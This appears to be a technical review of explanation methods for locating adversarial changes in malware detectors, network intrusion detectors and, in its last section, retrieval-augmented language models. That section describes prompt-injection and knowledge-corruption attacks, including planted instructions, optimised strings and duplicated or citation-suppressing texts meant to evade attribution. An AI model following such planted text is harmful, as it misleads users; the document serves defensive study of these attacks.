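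The results contain stronger evidence of explainer error than the paper points out. In logistic regression, a feature's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other features, so if a binary feature's current value supports "malware", its other value can't also support "malware". Yet LIME rated 6% of the changes in the guided attack on logistic regression as negative after rating the same features as good ones to change, so at least one of the two ratings must be wrong in each case.

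The results for the random forest are more ambiguous. LIME rated every change in the guided attack as likely to help the attacker beforehand, and about half of them as harmful to the attack afterwards, although the attack succeeded completely. Features in a random forest interact, so some of these reversals may be real.

For the extra trees classifier, weak correlation was mostly due to neutral changes rather than negative ones. In the guided attack, only 1.2% of changes were negative, but 51.9% of inputs had a precision of 0.5 or less. At least half of the changes to each of those inputs were neutral or negative, so at least about a quarter of all changes, averaged over inputs, must have been neutral. LIME can give features zero weight, making changes to them neutral, when its settings cap the number of nonzero weights.

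### When a negative attribution is neither waste nor noise

An explainer can also give a negative attribution to a change the attack needs, even when its calculations are correct. Let f be the benign score minus the malware score, and suppose an attacker adds features B and C.

| Features added | f | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | Malware |
| B only | −1.7 | Malware |
| C only | −0.5 | Malware |
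| Both | +0.5 | Benign |

Fitting a weighted sum to these four cases with equal weights gives B a coefficient of −0.1 and C a coefficient of +1.1. B is therefore a negative change by the definition above, even though the attack fails without it. The coefficient is negative because the fit averages B's effect with and without C, and B hurts the attack more when C is absent than it helps when C is present.

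Features that the detector ignores can get negative attributions too. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, proved this for conditional SHAP, a version that fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the ones present. If a detector uses only feature B but the input list also contains R, the attribution of R is

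½ · (average score of programs with this value of R − average score of all programs)

Suppose the average malware score is 0.5 overall but 0.7 among programs that import a certain library. Importing that library then gets an attribution of +0.1 towards "malware", even if the detector does not use that feature. An attacker who adds the import does not change the score, but the comparison would count the addition as a negative change. If the average among such programs were 0.3 in another dataset, the attribution would be −0.1 and the same addition would count as a positive change.

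Mohseni and colleagues also added exact copies of features to EMBER data, and the originals lost about half of their attribution in one boosted-tree model. They describe the detector as fixed, but they also describe trees choosing between a feature and its copy, which suggests that they retrained it. If so, the new model may have used the copies, and they should then receive some of the attribution. The proof doesn't depend on this experiment, but it doesn't apply directly to LIME, which Amich and Eshete used for all their malware classifiers.

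### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Amich and Eshete had both the original and the attacked inputs, so they could have measured the effect of each change without an explainer. For logistic regression, this requires no extra model runs, because the sign of a feature's weight shows whether adding it helped the attack. If the features LIME rated as negative, about 39% of those added in the unguided attack, have weights that favour "malware", the attack wasted those changes. If most of them have weights that favour "benign", LIME was wrong.

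The other classifiers need a direct test of each change:

1. Restore one changed feature to its original value, run the classifier again and record how far the benign score falls. A fall means the change was helping.
2. Start from the original program and apply the same changes in many random orders, recording how much each one moves the score. This catches redundant changes, which step 1 misses.
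3. Repeat LIME with different random samples and record how often each attribution changes sign.

If LIME rates a change as negative but both direct measurements show that it helped the attack, LIME is wrong. If both show that it hurt the attack, the attacker made a mistake. In the example with B and C, the two measurements disagree about B, which indicates an interaction. Testing 20 changes in 200 random orders takes only about 4,000 runs. The classifier can score every intermediate feature list, although some may not correspond to a working program.

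The test would be cleaner if the experimenter removed unnecessary changes before running LIME. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) uses an attack tool, MAB-Malware, that already does most of this. After evading a detector, the tool retests each modification and drops any that the evasion doesn't need. The experimenter would then confirm that undoing any one of the remaining changes brings back the label "malware". Every remaining change would be necessary, so if LIME still rated a third of them as negative, the attacker's mistakes could not be the reason.

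## Network traffic and test inputs that break protocol rules

In the malware examples, an investigator could remove one feature without changing the others. The features of network traffic depend on one another, so changing one at a time can produce a record of an impossible connection. If an explainer relies on such records, its attributions may describe how the model treats traffic that could never occur.

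### How traffic becomes a list of features

An intrusion detection system watches a network for malicious activity, such as password guessing or a flood of requests meant to overload a server (denial of service). Many systems classify flow records instead of reading every packet. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally these are the source and destination addresses and ports, and the transport protocol. The flow record lists measurements of the whole set, such as its total number of bytes.

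The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* is one of the standard datasets. Its creators built a test network of 420 computers and 30 servers, attacked it from 50 machines and described each traffic flow with more than 80 features. These include its duration, its smallest, average and largest packet sizes, and counts of flags, which are one-bit signals in a packet's header. Two of these flags, PSH and URG, exist only in the TCP protocol, so their counts are always zero for flows that use UDP, a simpler protocol.

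El-Mahmoud and colleagues, whose study of network traffic came up earlier for its measures of recovery, group such rules into four kinds:

- Domain rules limit single features. For example, a duration can't be negative.
- Order rules compare features. The largest packet can't be smaller than the average one.
- Gate rules switch features off. If the protocol isn't TCP, the TCP-only flags must be zero.
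- Derived-feature rules fix a value exactly. A stored range of packet sizes must equal the largest size minus the smallest.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) automatically inferred rules from NSL-KDD, an older set of connection records. One less obvious rule is that a TCP connection that the other side rejected must have zero bytes sent, because the dataset counts bytes only after the connection is established.

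### What impossible samples do to a linear fit

LIME varies each feature separately, so it can add PSH flags to a UDP flow or make the average packet larger than the largest one. The problem is worst for features derived from other features. If LIME adds independent noise to the largest packet size, the smallest and the range, the range will almost never equal the largest minus the smallest, so nearly every sample breaks a rule. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) found with a statistical test that LIME's samples differed significantly from the training data, and that the surrogate sometimes fit worse when the difference was larger.

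For example, suppose two detectors use the same two yes-or-no features, whether a flow uses UDP and whether it contains PSH flags. They give the same score to every record that can occur, but different scores to a UDP flow with PSH flags, which is impossible.

| Record | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, no PSH flags | 0 | 0 |
| TCP, PSH flags | 0 | 0 |
| UDP, no PSH flags | 1 | 1 |
| UDP, PSH flags (impossible) | 1 | −3 |

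Fitting a weighted sum to all four records gives UDP a weight of +1 for detector A and −1 for detector B. In the surrogate for B, UDP therefore lowers the score, although it raises the detector's score on all real traffic. If we fit the sum to only the three possible records, both detectors get the same weights, +1 for UDP and 0 for PSH flags.

Detector B needn't be the work of anyone malicious. Training puts no direct limit on a model's score for a combination that never appears in the data, so the score there could be almost anything. (A dishonest developer can also exploit this freedom to mislead LIME.)

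### The invariance theorem

El-Mahmoud and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They call a record rule-valid if it satisfies every rule on a declared list. If two models give identical answers on all rule-valid records, an explainer that runs them only on such records, with the same random draws, returns the same attributions for both.

The proof is by induction on the explainer's queries. The first query depends only on the input and the random draws, so it is the same for both models. Both return the same output for it, so the next query is also the same. Conversely, if the output on a single invalid record can change the attributions, two models that agree on valid records may get different explanations.

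The models have to match on whatever information the explainer uses. Identical scores are enough for LIME but not for gradient-based methods. For instance, if v is always zero in valid records, f = 0 and g = v have the same score on all of them, but their gradients with respect to v are 0 and 1.

The theorem also has a version for explainers that sometimes break the rules. The chance that the two explanations differ is at most the chance that a run includes an invalid record, or the smaller of the two chances if the models have different ones. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of samples grows. If LIME draws 1,000 samples and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one does is 63%. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure how often standard LIME breaks their rules.

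An explainer can be invariant without being correct, though. One that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy the theorem. The theorem rules out only one source of error, so whether following the rules helps to locate an attack has to be tested by experiment.

### A version of LIME that follows the rules

The rule-following version, PA-LIME (for "protocol-aware"), changes only how LIME generates its samples:

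1. Draw a protocol at random, as often as it occurs in the training data.
2. Draw each categorical or yes-or-no feature from the training records with that protocol, and add random noise to the continuous features.
3. Repair the sample. This restores the order of the packet statistics, sets switched-off features to zero and recalculates derived ones.
4. Run the model on the repaired sample.
5. Fit the same kind of weighted surrogate as standard LIME.

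The repaired samples follow the declared rules, but some may still be impossible. Step 2 draws features separately, so it could combine a rejected connection with a positive number of bytes unless a declared rule forbids it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between records that follow the rules, records that resemble real data, and records that an actual sequence of packets could produce. They did not test for the last two, which are stricter conditions.

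A simpler precaution is to leave the most constrained features alone. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) tests the stability of explanations by slightly changing nine continuous statistics, but not protocols or flags. This avoids breaking gate rules but can still break order rules. In a flow whose packets are all the same size, the smallest, average and largest sizes are equal, so even tiny separate changes can put them in the wrong order. The test also provides no information about an attack on the flags.

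### Does following the rules help to find the altered features?

To test this, El-Mahmoud and colleagues attacked a neural network with FGSM and applied the same repair routine to the attacked records. They then checked how highly each explainer ranked the features the attack had changed, and averaged the results over four datasets.

| Explainer | Altered feature ranked first | Recovery in the top three | Mean rank of altered features |
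|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.064 | 0.200 | 73.0 |
| PA-LIME | 0.152 | 0.384 | 41.2 |
| SHAP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 123.0 |
| PA-SHAP | 0.038 | 0.122 | 87.5 |

PA-LIME ranked an altered feature first more than twice as often as LIME did, but it still ranked an unaltered one first about 85% of the time. El-Mahmoud and colleagues reasonably describe the result as a cue for investigators rather than a basis for automatic responses. An analyst should look beyond the first feature, since recovery rises to 0.384 with the top three.

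The study doesn't report the mean rank a random ranking would give, but we can calculate a lower bound from the table. SHAP's mean rank of 123 means the records had at least 123 features on average after encoding, so a random ranking would have a mean rank of at least 62. PA-LIME's 41.2 is clearly better than that. LIME's 73.0 is worse than random unless the records averaged more than about 145 features, so part of PA-LIME's improvement may come from correcting misleading rankings from LIME.

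A bigger problem is that the study doesn't define which features count as altered. FGSM normally changes nearly every feature, and for that reason Grini, Taheri and colleagues (*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, 2025) consider it poorly suited to network traffic. If every changed feature had counted, LIME's top feature would almost always have been correct. The test must therefore have used a narrower definition, perhaps based on the size of the change or on what remained after the repair. The latter might favour PA-LIME, because the same repair routine shaped both PA-LIME's samples and the attacked records.

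The repair also undoes some attacks, reducing FGSM's success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% at a step size of 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1. Records that the network labelled correctly after the repair have no error to explain, and the study doesn't report whether the localisation test excluded them.

Protocol rules are less of an obstacle to attackers who account for them. Grini and colleagues ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD and found that up to 80.3% of the examples, depending on the attack, were invalid. But Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, built the rules into the attack and reached success rates above 95% on NSL-KDD and another traffic dataset. Even when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attacks succeeded.

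That five-feature attack would be a much better test of localisation. The experimenter would know which features the attacker could change, and every attacked record would follow the protocol rules without being repaired. The chance level would also be easy to calculate, since a random ranking of the 123 features would put one of the five first about 4% of the time.

### A better locator with worse scores

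PA-LIME found more of the altered features, but on the neural network it did worse on repeatability and faithfulness, two common measures of an explanation's quality. Repeatability is the Jaccard overlap between the top features in repeated runs on the same record. To measure faithfulness, El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced top-ranked features with their average values, recorded how far the score for the true class fell, and correlated these drops with the sizes of the attributions. Faithfulness is different from fidelity, which is how well the surrogate fits its samples.

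| Dataset | Faithfulness, LIME | Faithfulness, PA-LIME | Repeatability, LIME | Repeatability, PA-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The averages obscure differences between datasets. PA-LIME was more repeatable than standard LIME on the first two datasets, and less repeatable only on the two where standard LIME scored a perfect 1.00. A perfect score is odd for a method that draws random samples, especially since LIME scored only 0.17 and 0.37 on the other two. Perhaps a few features had such large effects on impossible records that they ranked highest every time, in which case LIME would be repeating the same mistake. The results can't confirm this, because a fixed random seed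 on those two datasets would also produce perfect scores.

On NSL-KDD, PA-LIME improved on both measures. The localisation results aren't broken down by dataset, so most of the improvement in localisation could also come from NSL-KDD. If so, there would be no conflict to explain. The conflict also doesn't appear with a random forest, for which PA-LIME raised average faithfulness from 0.38 to 0.49 and repeatability from 0.69 to 0.74, although the localisation test covered only the neural network.

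If the conflict is real, however, a weakness in the faithfulness test might produce it. The test replaces a feature with its average, which can also break protocol rules, for example by giving a UDP flow the average number of PSH flags. An explainer that has learned how the model behaves on impossible records could then do well because the test uses such records too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that apparent faithfulness can come entirely from a model's poor performance on unnatural inputs.

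The correlation can also be low for a correct explanation, because it seems to compare absolute attributions with signed drops in the score. Suppose a linear model has three features that contribute +1, −3 and +2 to the true class's score, relative to the average record. The absolute attributions are 1, 3 and 2, but replacing each feature with its average lowers the score by 1, −3 and 2. The correlation is −0.76, even though the explanation is exact. Features that oppose the true class are common in attacked records, so a negative value like PA-LIME's −0.07 is hard to interpret.

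An investigator shouldn't use faithfulness scores to choose an explainer for diagnosing an attack, because even a perfect faithfulness test would measure support for a label rather than what the attacker changed.

Low repeatability is a more practical concern. If the comparison used the top five features, an overlap of 0.46 would mean two runs typically shared about three of them. An analyst could run PA-LIME several times and keep the features that recur. Each run took about 1.7 seconds on the study's prototype.

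PA-LIME was also poor at finding the features that experts associate with each kind of malicious traffic. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, its top 15 features included only 6.4% of those on the experts' lists, while choosing 15 of about 80 features at random would find around 19%. An analyst who wants to know what kind of intrusion took place would therefore need a different explainer.

### Searching for the smallest correction

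Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain errors without fitting a surrogate. They take a misclassified record x and look for the smallest change that makes the model label it correctly. In its simplest form, the search finds the corrected record x̂ that minimises

Σ qᵢ · (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

subject to two conditions: the model gives x̂ the correct label, and every feature stays within the range seen in training. The cost qᵢ sets how expensive it is to change feature i. The features that change most are the explanation. This is an adversarial attack run in reverse, and it uses gradients in the same way.

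Researchers tested the search on NSL-KDD with a linear classifier and a neural network, which labelled 93.6% and 95.5% of the test records correctly. All the normal connections that the models mistook for denial of service had a duration of zero, and the search corrected these errors partly by lengthening the connections. Many connections to the same host and few successful logins also contributed to the errors. When the search could also change categorical features, it kept the protocol but changed the service in almost every record, usually from "private".

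Marino and colleagues considered these explanations satisfactory because they matched expert knowledge. This only tests plausibility, like judging a heat map by eye. Nobody had altered the records, so there was no attack to find and no known answer to compare the explanations with. The corrections were also so small that the original and corrected records were nearly indistinguishable in a two-dimensional plot. Changes that small may exploit the model's weaknesses instead of repairing what was unusual about the record.

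Restoring an attacked record's original values would correct its label, so the smallest correction can't be larger than the attacker's perturbation when both are measured the same way. If the search finds this smallest correction, its size is a lower bound on how much the attacker changed. The correction may involve different features from the ones the attacker changed.

### When the search and a linear fit name different features

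Suppose a detector labels a denial-of-service flow "normal". Its score for "normal" minus its score for "denial of service" is

f = 0.5 · (bytes sent) + 2 · (duration) − 2.2

Both features are measured in standard deviations from the average. The flow's values are 4 for bytes sent and 0.3 for duration, so f = 2 + 0.6 − 2.2 = 0.4.

| | Bytes sent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 2 |
| Value in the attacked record | 4 | 0.3 |
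| Contribution measured from the average | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Smallest correction, equal costs | −0.05 | −0.19 |

A linear fit that measures contributions from the average picks bytes sent, which supports the wrong label more than three times as strongly as duration does. The search for the smallest correction picks duration, because a one-unit change in duration moves the score four times as far as a one-unit change in bytes sent. Both answers are exact, but they differ because a feature's contribution depends on its weight and its distance from the reference, while the smallest correction depends only on the weights and the penalties for changing each feature.

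Neither answer identifies the attacker's change. The attacker might have raised bytes sent from 3 to 4, if f was −0.1 before the attack, or raised duration from 0 to 0.3, if f was −0.2. Both attacks turn a correctly labelled flow into the same record, so no method given only that record and the model can identify the change in both cases.

Interactions between features can make the disagreement more extreme. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example of a system that makes a decision when the score A + B + 10AC + 10BC is at least 1. All three features are present, so the score is 22. SHAP gives C the largest attribution, 10, and gives A and B 6 each. A linear fit to all eight combinations gives the same numbers. But removing C never changes the decision, because A or B alone brings the score to 1. The only minimal set of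 features whose removal changes the decision is A and B.

Disagreements are also common in practice. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on models that predict income and credit risk. On a credit dataset with 20 features, changing just one of the top three LIME or SHAP features changed the prediction less than half the time, while changing the other 17 features nearly always did. That comparison is uneven because it changes one feature in the first case and 17 in the second. But the two features that a counterfactual search changed most often, in 98% of the test cases, were ranked 13th and 18th on average by LIME.

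The penalty for changing each feature plays the same role in the search as the reference does in a linear fit. If the penalty for changing duration is 16 times the penalty for changing bytes sent, the search in the example above changes bytes sent four times as much as duration and identifies bytes sent instead. An investigator can set the penalties according to what an attacker could plausibly alter. For example, Sheatsley and colleagues note that an attacker may have no control over round-trip times, so the search should leave those fixed.

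The search must also follow the protocol rules. Even if each feature stays within its training range, a correction can still add bytes to a rejected connection, and a correction that no real flow could match is as uninformative as LIME's impossible samples. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, and notes that methods which favour realistic corrections may produce less simple ones. For locating an attack, the added realism could be worth less than the lost simplicity. If the attacker changed two features, a realistic correction that adjusts ten others to match will be harder to trace back to those two.

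## Malicious text in a language model's context

Many systems built on language models retrieve documents before they answer. A search assistant, for example, finds web pages that match the question and adds them to the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input. Anyone who can edit one of those pages can therefore influence the answer.

Attackers mainly use malicious text in two ways. In prompt injection, they plant an instruction that the model follows as if the user had given it, and in knowledge corruption, they plant a false statement that the model repeats as fact. A model can also repeat a false statement that no attacker planted. Google's AI search once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because its context included a joke from a Reddit thread. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) collected 303 comments from that thread and traced the advice to the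 joke, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B in place of Google's.

The components are now sentences or passages, and the investigator wants to know which of them caused the answer.

### ContextCite: LIME for sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, adapted LIME to this problem. They distinguish the sentences that caused a statement from those that back it up, as a citation would. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence backs up the result, but the misread one still caused it. ContextCite looks for causes, in these steps:

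1. Split the context into d sentences and keep the model's original response R fixed.
2. Draw a random list v of ones and zeros, with equal chances of each, and delete the sentences marked 0.
3. Compute f(v), the probability that the model would produce R from the remaining text. This is the product of the probabilities of R's tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model doesn't have to write a new answer.
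4. Convert the probability to log-odds with the logit function, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 n times, then find the intercept b and weights w that minimise Σ [g(vᵢ) − b − w · vᵢ]² + λ Σ |wⱼ|.
6. Use the weights as attributions.

The fit in step 5 is called LASSO. Its second term penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 random removals. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of 98 weights would fit the 32 measurements perfectly. LASSO selects a set with few nonzero weights, which works if only a few sentences matter. In theory, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter.

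Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as a linear model predicts.

ContextCite gives all the altered contexts equal weight. LIME's default kernel does nearly the same when there are dozens of components. SHAP's kernel weights the contexts much less evenly, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that using it identified less influential sentences, especially with few removals.

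The log-odds in step 4 matter more than the choice between LIME's kernel and equal weights. Suppose an attacker plants two sentences that each add 4 to the log-odds of the wrong answer. Depending on the starting log-odds, one sentence may be enough to make the wrong answer likely, or it may take both.

| Planted sentences present | Both needed: log-odds | Both needed: probability | Either enough: log-odds | Either enough: probability |
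|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.2% | −2 | 12% |
| One | −2 | 12% | +2 | 88% |
| Both | +2 | 88% | +6 | 99.8% |

A weighted sum fits both attacks exactly on the log-odds scale but neither on the probability scale. As with the OR and AND attacks, the intercept distinguishes the two. Real models won't always be this simple, but the Antarctica example comes close.

### Did ContextCite find the planted text?

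Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three kinds of attack. For the first, they wrote 20 prompt injections by hand, with aims such as spreading misinformation or making the model refuse to answer, and hid them in Wikipedia articles. The second used a search algorithm to find a short string of characters that would make the model refuse to summarise an article, but only 22 of 1,000 attempts worked. The third surrounded an instruction with text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model obey it, and succeeded in 91 of 100 cases.

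| Attack | Model | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Optimised string | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Optimised text around an instruction | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

These results are much better than any explainer achieved on images or audio, where the top-ranked segment was usually wrong. The paper's summary figure of more than 95% seems to pool all 133 cases, about two-thirds of which come from the last row. The rates for the other two attacks are lower, and their samples are so small that one more miss would lower either rate by about five percentage points.

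Some of the misses look like problems with the test rather than with ContextCite. In one, the article included a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, and ContextCite ranked that sentence first as the reason for the refusal. The model refused even without the planted string, so the attack hadn't caused the refusal. The test counted ContextCite's answer as a miss even though it was correct.

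In other misses, the attack only partly worked. One planted instruction made the model mention the wrong variety of pool in an answer about a pool player, but the rest of the answer came from the article. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence in the top three but not first. ContextCite can also attribute a single phrase of the response, and attributing only the wrong words would probably have given a clearer result.

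### When sentences suit a linear fit better than pixels

The main reason for the better results is probably that deleting a planted sentence undoes exactly what the attacker did, as removing an added feature did for malware. Blanking part of a photograph changes much more than the attacker did.

Deleting sentences also requires no filler, and an article with half its sentences missing is still readable. Many sentences state a complete fact, so they depend on one another less than pixels, which mean almost nothing without their neighbours. A typical answer also relies on only a few sentences.

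The advantage shrinks as the components get smaller. The weights predicted the effects of removals less accurately when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as components, on questions that required careful reading of a passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer depends on more words than sentences, and that words interact more strongly. Some sentences interact too. If one sentence introduces Charlie and the next begins with "He", deleting the first makes "He" refer to someone else.

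Repetition is a more serious problem for finding attacks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the response changes only when all of them are gone. An attacker can easily cause this by planting several copies. Each random removal deletes a given sentence half the time, so it deletes all of m copies with probability 1/2^m. Out of 32 altered contexts, about 16 lack the planted text if there was one copy, but on average only one does if there were five, which leaves almost no data on how the model responds without the planted text.

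They recommend checking the surrogate on a few removals that were not used to fit it. With five copies, this check has the same weakness as the fit, because nearly all of the resulting contexts would still contain at least one copy.

### Two sufficient texts and two necessary texts

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for contexts of tens of thousands of words, in which several texts may contribute to an answer. One of their examples is a question about when a television series returns. One text in the context instructs the model to output a certain date, and another states that date as a fact. Either text alone is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero.

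In another example, the model is asked whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Leave-one-out handles this case well, but a method that shows the model one text at a time would miss both, because neither supports the conclusion alone.

TracLLM has three parts, and the first is a group search that saves time:

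1. Keep halving the context until there are more than K groups of texts, where K is the number of texts to report.
2. Score every group with an existing attribution method.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every group contains a single text.

With 200 texts and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25 and never has more than ten groups at once. It takes at most six rounds and scores at most 58 groups. If each score averages over 20 random orders, the search needs about 1,160 runs of the model, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 texts separately. The later runs are also faster because the remaining context is shorter.

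TracLLM also modifies the standard way of estimating Shapley values. It adds the groups to an empty context in many random orders, then averages only the largest 20% of each group's contributions to the probability of the answer, instead of all of them.

To see why this helps, suppose any one of five texts is enough to change the model's answer. Only the first one added changes it, and each text is first in a fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.2, while the average of the largest fifth of its contributions is 1. If two texts are both necessary, each contributes only when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, but the average of the largest fifth is again 1. An irrelevant text would score 0 by either measure if the model's probabilities had no noise. In practice they fluctuate, and averaging only the largest contributions pushes the scores of irrelevant texts above 0.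 Using the largest fifth still seems worthwhile, since it raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90 in one test.

Finally, TracLLM runs the search with three scoring methods and takes each text's highest score. The methods are the modified Shapley estimate, leave-one-out, and showing the model one text at a time. The combination is sensible because leave-one-out detects necessary texts and the one-at-a-time method detects sufficient ones.

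Wang and colleagues also prove that group search with exact Shapley values always finds the responsible texts in two idealised cases. In one, the answer appears exactly when at least one text from some set is present. In the other, it appears exactly when the whole set is present. In both cases, a group with no text from the set never changes the answer, so it scores zero, while any other group scores above zero. If K is at least the size of the set, the search therefore keeps every group that contains a text from the set.

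They infer that an attacker would find it hard to make planted text effective and also hide it from TracLLM. That seems plausible for strong attacks, but the proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two cases or noisy estimates. The set can also include genuine texts. In the television example, the text that states the date might come from an honest news article. Both texts caused the answer, so somebody has to read them to tell which one an attacker planted.

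### How TracLLM compares with other explainers

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and two kinds of attack. For prompt injection, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document and split the document into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, they used PoisonedRAG, which adds five texts supporting a false answer to a database, and retrieved 50 texts for each question. Each method had to name five texts.

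The table gives precision (the share of those five that contained planted material) and the average time per answer. The prompt injection results are for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The PoisonedRAG results are for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Method | Precision, prompt injection | Seconds | Precision, PoisonedRAG | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
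| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| LIME/ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| One text at a time | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

TracLLM found 89% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG. Gradients did no better than choosing five of the 50 texts at random, which would give a precision of 0.10. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in long contexts. Saturation may also contribute, since the context contained five texts that were each sufficient to produce the attacker's answer. Saturation certainly explains the poor results of leave-one-out, because removing one of these texts leaves the others in place.

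ContextCite did worse than in its own tests, even with 500 altered contexts instead of its default 64. The five copies are the likely reason, since only about 16 of the 500 contexts would lack all of them.

The one-at-a-time method in the table nearly matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. Each planted text was sufficient alone, so this test can't show much benefit from considering combinations. TracLLM's advantage was clearer when the attacker planted only one text. It found 93% of the injected passages and 92% of the false texts, while the one-at-a-time method found 84% and 78%.

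The difference was much larger when the attack needed both of two planted texts to work. In the knowledge corruption version, one text contained a false claim attributed to a particular source, and the other directed the model to rely on that source. With GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM found 95% of the planted material for prompt injection and 91% for knowledge corruption, while the one-at-a-time method found 14% and 36%.

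TracLLM's group search mainly saves time, because an ordinary Shapley estimate can match TracLLM if it uses enough random orders. On MuSiQue, the ordinary estimate had a precision of 0.95 with 20 orders instead of five, but it took about 31 minutes per answer, compared with under seven minutes for TracLLM.

Investigators can also check a diagnosis by deleting the suspected texts and asking the question again. With three planted texts per question on Natural Questions, the attack produced the false answer 50% of the time. Deleting the five texts that TracLLM ranked highest reduced the rate to 7%, close to the 5% without any attack.

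Asking a model to cite its own sources takes far less compute, and GPT-4o did this with a precision of 0.88 on Natural Questions. But precision fell to 0.50 when the planted texts also discouraged the model from citing them.

### Using attention instead of removals

For each new token a language model generates, every attention head (one of many parallel units in each layer) spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. These attention weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. Reading them takes almost no extra compute, so they are an attractive substitute for hundreds of removals. Averaging them over all heads is unreliable, though. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests of ContextCite, the average came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

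AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) proposed in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns which heads to trust. The score of a sentence s is

τ(s) = Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the sentence, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients θₕ, AT2 removes random sentences from many training examples and fits the scores to the resulting changes in the response's probability. It is still a linear surrogate, but the coefficients belong to the model rather than to one input, so explaining a new answer requires no removals. The paper reports that AT2 performs about as well as methods that use many removals for each answer.

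*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of the plain average. One is that attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over a whole passage dilutes the signal. AttnTrace therefore averages attention over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most.

The other weakness is that several planted texts split the attention among them. If a head can't distinguish m tokens from one another, it must give them equal weights of at most 1/m. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random samples of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. With five planted texts, a sample contains two of them on average, so each of those two receives more attention.

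They ran the attention methods on the same two tests.

| Method | Precision, prompt injection | Seconds | Precision, PoisonedRAG | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.87 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.96 | 9 |

AttnTrace beat TracLLM on both tests and was more than 15 times as fast. It also found at least 98% of the planted material when two texts were both necessary, without testing combinations of texts. When the attacker split an instruction into four scattered pieces, AttnTrace's top five passages included 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset, and its top ten included 88% to 98%.

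AT2 did worse than the plain average on PoisonedRAG. Wang and colleagues suspect that the most useful heads differ between tasks, so coefficients learned on one task may not suit another. If so, this is a drawback of fitting the surrogate once instead of for each input.

Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not whether a passage changed the answer. Deleting the passage provides that evidence. On Natural Questions, removing the five texts AttnTrace ranked highest cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 49% to 4%.

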